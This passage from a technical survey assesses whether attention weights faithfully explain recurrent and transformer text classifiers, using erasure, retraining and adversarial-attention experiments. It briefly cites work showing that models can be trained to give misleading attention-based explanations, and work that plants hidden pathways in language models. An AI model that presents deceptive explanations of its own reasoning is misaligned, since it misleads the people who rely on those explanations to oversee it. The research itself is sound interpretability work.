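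They removed items from the attention layer of a trained network and checked whether the label changed. To do this, they set the weights of the chosen items to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so that they summed to 1 again, and reran the classifier at the end of the network. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first item gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the classifier might react to the shrinkage rather than to the missing item.

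The experiments used four collections of text. Three contain reviews whose ratings the network predicts, with ten rating classes for IMDB and five each for Amazon and Yelp. The fourth, Yahoo Answers, consists of questions on ten topics. Average text length ranges from 73 words (Amazon) to 395 words (IMDB).

Half of the networks were hierarchical, applying attention to the words within each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in these networks they removed whole sentences. The other half were flat, with one attention layer over all the words of the text. Each design came in three versions, one with a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the two nearest words (or sentences) on each side, and one with no encoder. With four datasets, this made 24 networks, 16 of which had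 an encoder.

### Removing one item

The first test compares the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight to the effect of removing another item picked at random. Removing the top item changed the output probabilities more in the great majority of texts. When it changed them less, the two items' weights were usually close.

This result is weaker than it sounds. As in the deletion test on the averaging encoder, removing item t moves the weighted average in proportion to αₜ/(1 − αₜ). This factor is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, so the item with more weight has a ninefold advantage regardless of what either item contains. It is more surprising that removing one item often had nearly the same effect as removing the other, even when their weights differed by 0.4.

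The predicted label seldom changed. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, removing only the top sentence changed the label in 8 to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing only the random sentence changed it in 1 to 3%. Neither removal changed it in 84.2% of IMDB reviews, 87.1% of Amazon reviews, 87.7% of Yelp reviews and 89.6% of Yahoo questions. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts usually had ten sentences or fewer. They thought the likely reason was repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

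### Removing items in order

If several items share the evidence, a fairer test is to remove them together. Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of the attention ranking downwards until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items that changes the label, but finding it means trying every subset, and a text of only 30 words has about a billion. Instead they compared attention with three other rankings:

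- a random order;
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, from the highest to the lowest;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

This gradient measures how much the predicted label would gain if an item received slightly more attention weight, so it depends on whether the item's vector supports the label. The gradient in Jain and Wallace's test instead measures the effect of changing a word's input vector.

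Suppose a review has four sentences with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and θ·hₜ values of −1, 1, 3 and −1. The score is 0.4, so the label is "positive". The first sentence has the most weight but counts against that label, so removing it raises the score to 1.33. Removing the second sentence as well raises it to 1.67, and the score turns negative only when the third is also removed. Both the gradient and the product rank the third sentence first, and removing it alone lowers the score to −0.25.

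Removing words or sentences in order of attention usually changed the decision after fewer removals than a random order, but it often took many more removals than ordering by the gradient or the product. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

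In 14 of the 24 networks, however, removing the item with the largest gradient changed the label less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. This makes sense because an item can support the label strongly and still have too little weight for its removal to matter. Ranking items by the product of gradient and weight avoids that problem. In every network, removing the item with the largest product changed the label more often than removing the one with the largest weight.

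### How the encoder changes the result

Many labels did not change until nearly all the attended words or sentences had been removed, whichever ranking the researchers used. This was most striking in the flat recurrent networks, which spread their attention over as many as several hundred words. To understand why such a network produced its label, a person would have to consider most of the text at once. Serrano and Smith doubted that such a large set of words would explain much, even if it were the smallest set whose removal changed the label.

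The flat networks with convolutional encoders changed their labels after a much smaller share of words was removed, and for those without an encoder the share was much smaller still. On Amazon reviews, even the least efficient of the four rankings required removing more than half of the words in only 12.4% of texts. In these networks, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, but ranking by the product of the two often required fewer removals than either.

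Serrano and Smith attributed this to the way recurrent encoders mix information between words, and took it as confirmation that weights need not map neatly back to words. If information about "dreadful" has spread to thirty vectors, removing the vector at "dreadful" still leaves it in the other twenty-nine. The choice of encoder mattered much less in the hierarchical networks, probably because the documents have so few sentences that two neighbours on each side cover much of the text.

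Without an encoder, random removals also changed the label sooner, which suggests that these networks' decisions were more fragile in general. That fragility may explain part of the difference. These networks were also less accurate. On Amazon reviews, the flat network scored 50.2% without an encoder, 54.4% with the convolutional one and 56.6% with the recurrent one. An early label change may therefore mean that the evidence is concentrated in a few words, or only that the network had low confidence in its decision.

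### Redundant and opposing evidence

The evidence against attention is that ranking vectors by the gradient or the product often changed the label with fewer removals, in the same network and the same text. This comparison is needed because even the best possible ranking takes many removals when thirty vectors carry the same evidence, so a late change of label does not by itself show that attention ranks the vectors wrongly.

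That comparison depends on a strict definition of importance, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge. They count an item as important if removing it helps to overturn the predicted label. In the four-sentence example, the first sentence has a large effect on the score, but it counts against the predicted label. A heat map would therefore mislead someone who reads it as "the network chose the label because of these sentences", but not someone who reads it as "the network took these sentences into account".

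The method also suits tasks with five or ten possible labels better than translation, where the model chooses each word from thousands and almost any removal might change its choice. The networks here have one attention computation per layer. Transformers have many, so researchers have had to adapt the test for them.

### Inputs unlike those in training

Rescaling the weights prevents the average from shrinking, but the input is still unusual for the network. A flat network that has always averaged over a hundred words may have to classify the average of its five least attended ones. If one item is left and the label still hasn't changed, the procedure replaces the average with a vector of zeros. If the label changes only then, the text counts as needing every item removed, even though the change depends on an arbitrary vector. Serrano and Smith excluded texts whose labels didn't change even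 then.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the experimenter tests a word by replacing it with a mask marker. The classifier has never seen the marker in training on this task, so its response depends largely on the weights it started with and on chance. Every importance score then includes that arbitrary response. The usual complaint was that nobody can tell whether a prediction fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this insufficient because, for one trained model, the prediction clearly changed because the experimenter removed the words.

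To remedy this, Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made BERT, a transformer, up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the scores of explanations considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they searched at random for the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by 56 points for the ordinary model and 32 for the one trained on erased texts. Hase and colleagues conclude that explanations can score well partly because strange inputs easily disrupt a model. But the extra training produced a different model, which may also have learned to use more of the evidence in each text.

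### Removing words and training again

An older remedy, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is to remove the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and train a new model on what remains. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removals, the top-ranked features held more useful information than random ones. However, if a clue is redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

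Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with redundancy by repeating the cycle. They masked the top 10% of words, trained a new model, used it to rank the remaining words again, masked another 10%, and so on. If "great" and "liked" both reveal a review's sentiment, "liked" should move to the top of the ranking once "great" is masked. They applied this to recurrent networks and datasets taken from Jain and Wallace. In the table, 0 means no better than masking words at random, and 100 means that the first removals destroyed all the useful information.

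| Task | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

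Attention is among the best methods on every task except SST, though some of the differences are well within the margin of error. This looks like the opposite of Serrano and Smith's result, but the two papers used different gradients. Madsen and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each input word, which ignores whether the word counts for or against the label. Serrano and Smith's gradient kept that information, which may be why it did so well.

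Retraining also means that each round tests a new model, so the result applies to a kind of network and a dataset rather than to one trained network and its prediction. The masks can also leak the label. If the procedure masks "bad" only in negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the new model can learn this. According to Madsen and colleagues, such leaks can make a ranking look worse than it is, but not better.

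Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious problem, at least for images. They blurred importance maps with a filter that had no access to the model or the image, so the blurring could not have added information about either. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. After blurring, the removed pixels tend to form patches, and removing patches hurts accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. When half of each bird photograph was removed, the retrained model was right 71% of the time if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random block. Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking can get a better score while containing no information about the model. A map that always marks the feature that determines the correct answer will score well even if the model relied on something else. Attention's good scores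 are therefore stronger evidence that it finds informative words than that the original network used them.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) returned to training on erased texts, but avoided retraining for every ranking. During training, they masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each batch and left the other half intact. They then ran a statistical test on the model's internal vectors to look for signs that masked texts were still unlike its training data. With this method, people can test explanations of the model they intend to use, provided that they trained it this way from the start.

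### Erasure in recent language models

Most users of large language models can't retrain them, and these models seem to be more sensitive to damaged text than small classifiers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted a text as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma on SST. For the version that follows general instructions, blocking attention to the top-ranked words made 63 to 81% of inputs unfamiliar, even though the text stayed the same. Replacing words with mask markers did so for more than 93%. For the version trained further on the task, no method of removal exceeded 3%. This second version may handle missing words well, but training on a narrow task also makes a model less sensitive to odd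 language, so the low figure may only reflect that reduced sensitivity.

They instead had another model rewrite the top-ranked words so that the text stayed fluent but the label changed. The fewer words it had to rewrite, the better the ranking. For the instruction-following version on SST, the best ranking needed about 41% of the words, only slightly fewer than the roughly 45% a random one needed. On news articles, no ranking was consistently better than random. They did not test attention as a ranking method. Rewriting also tests something slightly different from removal, because replacing "awful" with "wonderful" takes away one piece of evidence and adds another.

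Papers from 2026 disagree about how serious the problem is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls tests based on altered inputs unreliable for large language models, partly because unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal to answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, think much of the damage is superficial. In one of their examples, a model that detects brain tumours switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. They leave the model unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its output scores, so that its predictions on erased inputs match those on the originals. This reduced the bias in medical tests with images, tables and text, including questions put to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The same formula applies to every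 input with a given share missing, so it can correct a general bias towards "healthy" but not an odd reaction to one text.

Another approach gives each word a chance of removal that depends on its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that keeping words in proportion to their scores unfairly favours methods that give high scores to everything. More of the text remains, so the prediction is better preserved. They adjust the scores so that the test keeps the same number of words on average for every method.

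### Erasure inside the model

Serrano and Smith changed internal vectors rather than the text, but the same worry applies. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common ways of editing a model's internal vectors often produce vectors unlike any that arise naturally. Some of these are harmless because the difference doesn't affect the later layers. Others activate parts of the network that normal inputs leave inactive, and the model may then produce the expected answer through a computation it never normally performs.

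Serrano and Smith's networks are fairly safe from this second danger because only a linear layer and a softmax follow the last attention layer, leaving no inactive neurons for an unusual average to activate. The danger is greater in a transformer, where an edit to an early layer passes through many more layers before the output.

An edited vector's distance from natural ones does not reliably show whether a case is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, and switching them off showed which edits had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying the successful edits that had worked through a planted pathway. Forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and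 checking whether the answer changed worked better.

With that method, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes were suspicious when the search deliberately avoided the model's usual pathway for matching verbs to subjects. The method is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out hidden pathways that use such combinations.

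## Retraining the whole model to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, changed attention weights after training. The network's attention component had not computed the new weights, and perhaps would not have done so for any text. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in 2019 that such weights are not a real alternative to the ones a network has learned to produce. They argued that an experimenter has to train a whole network that attends elsewhere and still makes the same predictions to show that attention could have been different. They then trained such networks themselves, so their results support part of the claim they were disputing.

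They used six of Jain and Wallace's seven classification tasks and the same kind of network, a one-layer BiLSTM with attention. They left out the seventh task because some of its tweets were no longer on Twitter. They did not test question answering or sentence-pair tasks. They report F1 on the positive class, which combines precision and recall as it does for trees, but on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Separating the weights from the network

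Training adjusts the scoring function, the encoder and the output layer together, so each part adapts to the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people take a heat map seriously because the network learned to attend to those words. Weights that an experimenter inserts were not learned, so inserting them removes the link to training that made attention look like an explanation.

Jain and Wallace also ran a separate search for every text. This search can pick whatever weights suit one review, whereas a trained network has to compute its weights for all reviews from the same set of learned numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter show the difference on a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The network trained to attend elsewhere could shift its weights only partly and kept a weight above 0.1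 on several words.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the claim at issue. If the claim is that this prediction would have changed had the weights been different and everything else the same, then changing the weights by hand is the right experiment, even though the network would never have produced the new weights. But Jain and Wallace also wanted to treat the new weights as equally plausible explanations of the output, and the objection does apply to that claim.

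Jain replied in a blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model rather than a detached heat map, but asked why papers then print heat maps for a handful of examples. This is a good question, because a reader of a printed heat map sees only the weights and not the parts of the model that computed them.

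Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which one shows that A causes B by changing A while holding the other relevant variables fixed. They call such a change surgical. Since attention depends on every layer before it, they argue that nobody can change it surgically, so attention weights cannot give causal explanations.

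This seems too strong. Jain and Wallace held the encoded vectors and the output layer fixed while they changed the weights, and cutting a variable off from its usual causes is part of what Woodward means by an intervention. Their experiment measures the effect of the weights quite cleanly, but not the effect of a word, because a different word would change both the vectors and the weights.

### One explanation among several

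The other argument is that an explanation can be correct without being the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a two-way classifier reduces them to a single number. The 179 weights only have to satisfy two equations, because they must sum to 1 and give the original score. In general, this leaves 177 independent directions in which to change them without changing the prediction, as long as no weight becomes negative. On this view, Jain and Wallace were bound to find alternative weights, and finding them doesn't make the original explanation false.

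The comparison works for the narrow claim that the network gave a vector a certain weight, but less well for the claim that a word was responsible. The alternative weights may fall on other real evidence, such as "dreadful" in a review that also contains "awful". With a recurrent encoder, they may equally fall on unrelated words whose vectors contain copies of the same evidence. Finding such weights doesn't show which has happened.

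In a similar reply, Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the existence of a second explanation is not enough to refute the first, but this doesn't answer Jain's question, because evidence for the first has to come from somewhere else.

Researchers have since taken up the question of uniqueness in transformers, asking whether attention weights are identifiable, meaning that only one set of weights could have produced the attention layer's output. *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) connects identifiability with counterfactual explanation and faithfulness.

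### Networks with equal weights for every word

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks need attention. They trained a second version of each network in which every word had equal weight.

| Task | F1 with learned weights | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
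| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention clearly helps on the diabetes task and hardly matters for the two news tasks. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so the difference there is roughly three posts. The SST difference is about as large as the sampling error expected for 1,725 sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped the two news tasks, and kept SST as a borderline case.

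Dropping these tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find out what attention can do at its best. But it doesn't justify using attention heat maps to explain a news classifier, since Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with Jain and Wallace that the maps explain nothing on such tasks.

The test also shows only whether the task requires particular attention weights, not whether a given trained network relies on them. On IMDB, Vashishth and colleagues found that equal weights hurt performance far more when imposed after training than during it, which shows that a network can come to rely on weights it could have done without. A heat map of that network's weights might still show something the prediction depended on.

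### Eight runs of the same training

Two networks trained the same way on the same data differ a little because training starts from random numbers. Whether a divergence of 0.4 or 0.6 is remarkable depends on how much attention varies for this reason alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained their network from eight different random starts and compared the resulting attention weights with the originals, text by text.

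On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little from run to run, even though the task hardly needs attention. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal between runs. Jain and Wallace had also found very different weights for those patients, but Wiegreffe and Pinter consider that finding less impressive because ordinary retraining produces similar differences.

But the same observation counts against heat maps. If two ordinary training runs give a patient the same diagnosis but highlight different words, a doctor who sees one map learns at most how one network works, not which words in the record indicate that diagnosis. Wiegreffe later listed this among the signs that attention may be a bad explanation. In the 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe give three properties that attention should have if it is to explain faithfully: it should be necessary for good performance, hard to change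 without changing the predictions, and useful outside the network that produced it. Attention that varies between runs lacks the second property, although each map could still be correct about its own network.

### Training a network to copy predictions but not attention

For the main experiment Wiegreffe and Pinter took an ordinary trained network with predictions ŷ and attention weights α, and trained a new one, with predictions ŷ′ and weights α′, to minimise

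L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

summed over the texts. The first term penalises any departure from the original's predictions. The second rewards departure from its attention, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The correct labels play no part. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(α′ ‖ α) = Σₜ α′ₜ ln(α′ₜ/αₜ)

Moving the weights on three words from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gives a KL of 1.17. With λ = 0.001, the KL term lowers the new network's loss by about 0.0012, so the move reduces the total loss only if it shifts the probability of "positive" by less than that. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, KL has no upper limit. Putting all the weight on a word that originally had a millionth of it gives a KL of 13.8, so the loss pushes the new network especially hard towards words that the original ignored.

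They tried between 10 and 16 values of λ for each task. For each task, the table shows the network with the highest F1 among those whose attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original above 0.4. The last column shows networks with λ = 0, which were trained only to copy the predictions.

| Task | λ | F1, original network | F1, new network | Divergence of attention | Change in prediction (TVD) | TVD when λ = 0 |
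|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Moving about 60% of the attention weight from some words to words that had none, and leaving the rest alone, gives a divergence of 0.41. Attention in all four new networks diverges from the originals by at least this much, and the networks classify as well as the originals. Most of the remaining difference in predictions has nothing to do with attention, because a plain copy differs from the original nearly as much. Attending elsewhere added only 0.003 to 0.009 to the average change in probability.

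This improves on Jain and Wallace's result because a single network produces all the unusual heat maps by itself. However, it depends on the model assumption. The new network has its own encoder, so both heat maps could be faithful, each to the network it came from. Jain and Wallace's substitution avoids this problem by leaving the encoder and output layer unchanged. Each experiment avoids the main objection to the other, so it is significant that both found alternative heat maps.

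The plain copies also provide some evidence in favour of attention. With λ = 0, nothing in the loss refers to the original's attention, yet the copies' attention ended up close to it, with divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. Training seems to favour certain weights even when others would also work.

### How to read the trade-off

Each value of λ gives one point on a graph with the divergence of attention on the horizontal axis and the change in prediction on the vertical axis. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed judging attention by the shape of the curve through these points. If the curve is convex, nearly flat at first and then turning upwards, attention can change a lot before the predictions change much, which supports Jain and Wallace. If it is concave, rising steeply at the start, even a small change in attention changes the predictions substantially, which suggests that they depend on it.

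On IMDB, raising the divergence from 0.04 to 0.41 increased the change in prediction from 0.011 to 0.014. The change reached 0.022 at a divergence of 0.62, and 0.039 at 0.69, practically the maximum divergence. The curve is convex, as are most of the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this "does lend support to the claim that attention scores are easily manipulable". They add that Jain and Wallace's search greatly exaggerated how easy manipulation is, since its results lie far below the curve, with more divergence for less change in prediction.

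The clearest sign of the opposite shape was the nearly concave curve for patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace had also found these patients to be an exception. Across all patients, F1 on this task fell to 0.690 when the divergence reached 0.65 and to 0.643 at the maximum, both below the 0.706 that equal weights achieve. On SST, by contrast, a network's attention could move almost any distance with little change in its predictions. Equal weights changed the predictions even less than the trained networks did at a similar distance.

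The SST curve also shows how noisy these measurements are. When λ rose from 0.00052 to 0.000525, the divergence jumped from 0.15 to 0.51, and at 0.000535 it fell to 0.42. Such small changes in λ can hardly explain these swings, which probably come from chance differences between training runs.

The shape of the curve is also ambiguous. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe give two readings of a curve that rises quickly. It could mean that attention is hard to manipulate, which would support using it as an explanation. But the vertical differences are small and ordinary retraining produces a lot of variation, so it could just as well mean that even large changes in attention barely affect the predictions. The second reading seems safer for IMDB, where completely changing the attention moves the average probability by only four percentage points. Predictions on a few texts could flip without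 changing the average much, but F1 fell only from 0.906 to 0.885.

### Lending the weights to a simpler classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights carry information useful outside the network. They built a classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it preset weights for each text in both training and testing. If the weights mark informative words, this classifier should do well. They compared four sources of weights. For the networks that attend elsewhere, they used λ = 0.001, a more extreme setting than those in the previous table.

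| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, and nearly as well as the full BiLSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and measure something about the importance of words that doesn't depend on one model. With weights from the networks trained to attend elsewhere, the classifier mostly did poorly, and on SST and IMDB it did much worse than with equal weights. Its SST score in the table is 0.592, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by calling every sentence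 positive.

This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence against treating all sets of weights as equally good. It shows that the original weights fall on more informative words. For two reasons, it is less clear whether the original weights are also a more faithful account of how a network works.

One is that the IMDB network that attends elsewhere was itself an excellent classifier, with an F1 of 0.905. It could attend to words that are useless on their own because its encoder had brought evidence from the rest of the review into their vectors. Its heat map correctly records which vectors it used and still misleads a reader about the words, and the simple classifier's poor score only confirms that those words say little in isolation. Nothing in the test shows that the original network had not mixed its evidence in the same way to a lesser degree. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining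 machine learning models for natural language*, themselves warn that such mixing can make a heat map misleading. (The diabetes figure needs a further caution, because the network that supplied those weights had an F1 of only 0.690 to begin with.)

The other reason is that the BiLSTM processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so the weights can carry information from the whole text. For instance, the BiLSTM may give "good" little weight after "not", or give most of the weight to positive words once it has identified a review as positive. The simple classifier would benefit from this information, which it could not have computed itself. Some of its success may then come from the BiLSTM's prediction rather than the importance of the words.

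The exception is Anaemia, where the weights from the network trained to attend elsewhere were as good a guide as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter explain this by the data, in which most patients belong to the positive class and a handful of words identify them. Such helpful weights are hard to replace, so the new network's weights diverged less from the originals, by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 on the other tasks. But 0.58 is still large when the maximum is 0.69. On this task, two rather different heat maps seem equally informative, which is the situation Jain and Wallace had warned about.

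### What Wiegreffe and Pinter concede

Wiegreffe and Pinter's closing discussion is more cautious than their title. They say they have confirmed that alternative attention can be found for recurrent networks in some classification tasks, as Jain and Wallace had supposed. They write that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to supply the "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links its inputs to its outputs. They also accept that it makes sense to require a unique explanation if an explanation has to be faithful. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, studying the weights doesn't reveal how the inputs led to that prediction.

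They defend narrower claims. Attention gives a partial view of a model's workings, since it shows how the model weighted its vectors. Neither set of experiments refutes earlier papers that used attention to offer plausible reasons, though researchers would have to ask people whether those reasons are plausible, which neither pair of authors did. On some tasks, the learned weights also contain information about words that the alternatives lack. None of this establishes whether high attention to certain words leads the model to its prediction, a question they think earlier work had largely left open.

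The concession matters in practice because *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that a model can give very little attention to words it demonstrably uses, and that its attention weights can then mislead people who read them.

By 2023 the two sides largely agreed. Jain and Wiegreffe both accept that the two searches found alternative weights, with different degrees of success, and that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. Jain also acknowledged that the first paper had not made clear enough its assumption that explanations must be faithful. They jointly conclude that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They offer tests for those conditions but no threshold for passing them, so a researcher still has to decide how much attention can change, and with how little change in the predictions, before it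 no longer counts as an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), an outside review of the exchange, concludes that such inconsistent results give users no guarantee about attention on a new task.

### Question answering and sentence pairs

*Attention is not not Explanation* left open whether networks could learn to attend elsewhere on tasks other than classification. In 2022, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* tried the same loss on more tasks. The method worked to varying degrees on seven classification tasks. On AG News, the new network's attention diverged from the original's by 0.66 while its predictions changed by only 0.009, as expected for a task that doesn't need attention. On tweets about side effects, the attention diverged by only 0.19. On SNLI and the three bAbI question-answering tasks,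 the method did not produce different attention.

A likely reason is that in these networks, as in the ones Vashishth and colleagues tested, the question influences the answer only through the attention weights. To answer "Where is Sandra?", the network has to attend to a vector that encodes Sandra's location. To attend elsewhere, it would have to store the answer to every possible question in other vectors and retrieve the right one each time. Sentiment classification has only one question, so the encoder can compute the answer in advance and store it in any vector.

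The failure therefore supports the view that attention is harder to manipulate on tasks with two texts. It is weaker evidence than a success would be, because another value of λ or a longer search might have worked.

The 2022 study also estimated the mutual information between attended vectors and the network's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It did this for the vectors with the largest attention weight in each text, then for those with the second-largest, and so on. In ordinary BiLSTMs with the usual scoring function, the most attended vectors were also the most informative, with an average weighted τ of 0.92. In the networks that did learn to attend elsewhere, τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower after retraining.

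Such a network still attends to vectors that are informative about its own output, even though they belong to different words. This supports using the weights to find informative vectors, but it is a reason for caution about using them to explain which words matter. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't connected the vectors to the input. Its figures also pool many texts for each rank, so they describe the network's general behavior and could hide a text on which the most attended vector carried little information.

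### "An explanation" for a court case

Researchers still argue that attention is "an explanation" without being the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, the 2025 paper on predicting which laws apply to a case, cites this argument to defend its own use of attention. The paper's model has three attention heads for each law. When it predicts a law, it presents the sentence with the largest weight in each head as the explanation, so a user sees at most three sentences from a case description that may have seventy.

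This design avoids the most serious problem with the recurrent networks. The model turns each sentence into a vector separately, so a weight on one sentence can't refer to evidence from another. The paper also tested its explanations by removing the explanatory sentences. This stopped the model from predicting the law in 43% of 59,087 predictions for Indian criminal cases, but in only 12% of 1,657 predictions for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Given only the explanatory sentences, the model still predicted the law 71% of the time for the Indian cases and 90% for the European ones.

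For the European cases, the attended sentences are usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary, probably because long case descriptions are repetitive. That is roughly what "an explanation" ought to mean. But the paper also calls them the sentences "most responsible" for a law, a stronger claim that the 12% figure doesn't support.

The 90% is hard to interpret without a comparison. A case about ill-treatment in prison may contain dozens of sentences that would each lead the model to the article on torture, in which case sentences picked at random might do nearly as well as the attended ones. The paper gives no figure for random sentences. No version of the model was trained with equal weights for all sentences, which is the simplest of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, so we don't know whether the model needs its attention.

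## Training or building models so that attention explains their predictions

Much of the evidence against attention as an explanation in recurrent classifiers suggests that the encoder causes the problem by mixing information between words before the attention layer weights them. Some groups tried to fix this by changing the training so that the weight on a vector would be better evidence about the word at that position. Others built models whose classifier receives only a few selected words.

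### Keeping each vector close to its own word

An ordinary classifier gets no reward for keeping the vector at "film" about the word "film". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that this was why attention failed as an explanation in networks like Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM. They trained the same kind of network with an added penalty, which they called tying:

(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

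Here xₜ is the input vector of word t, before any mixing, and δ sets the size of the penalty. The encoder can still add context, but any departure from xₜ adds to the penalty. For comparison, they also trained networks that append xₜ to hₜ.

The penalty should make the weights matter more. The classifier's score is Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), and in an ordinary network θ·hₜ can be large even for "the", because the encoder has copied the verdict there. In a tied network it should be near zero for neutral words, so moving weight onto them pulls the score towards the undecided middle. Shuffling the weights did cost the tied networks more:

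| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss, word vector appended | Loss, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 |
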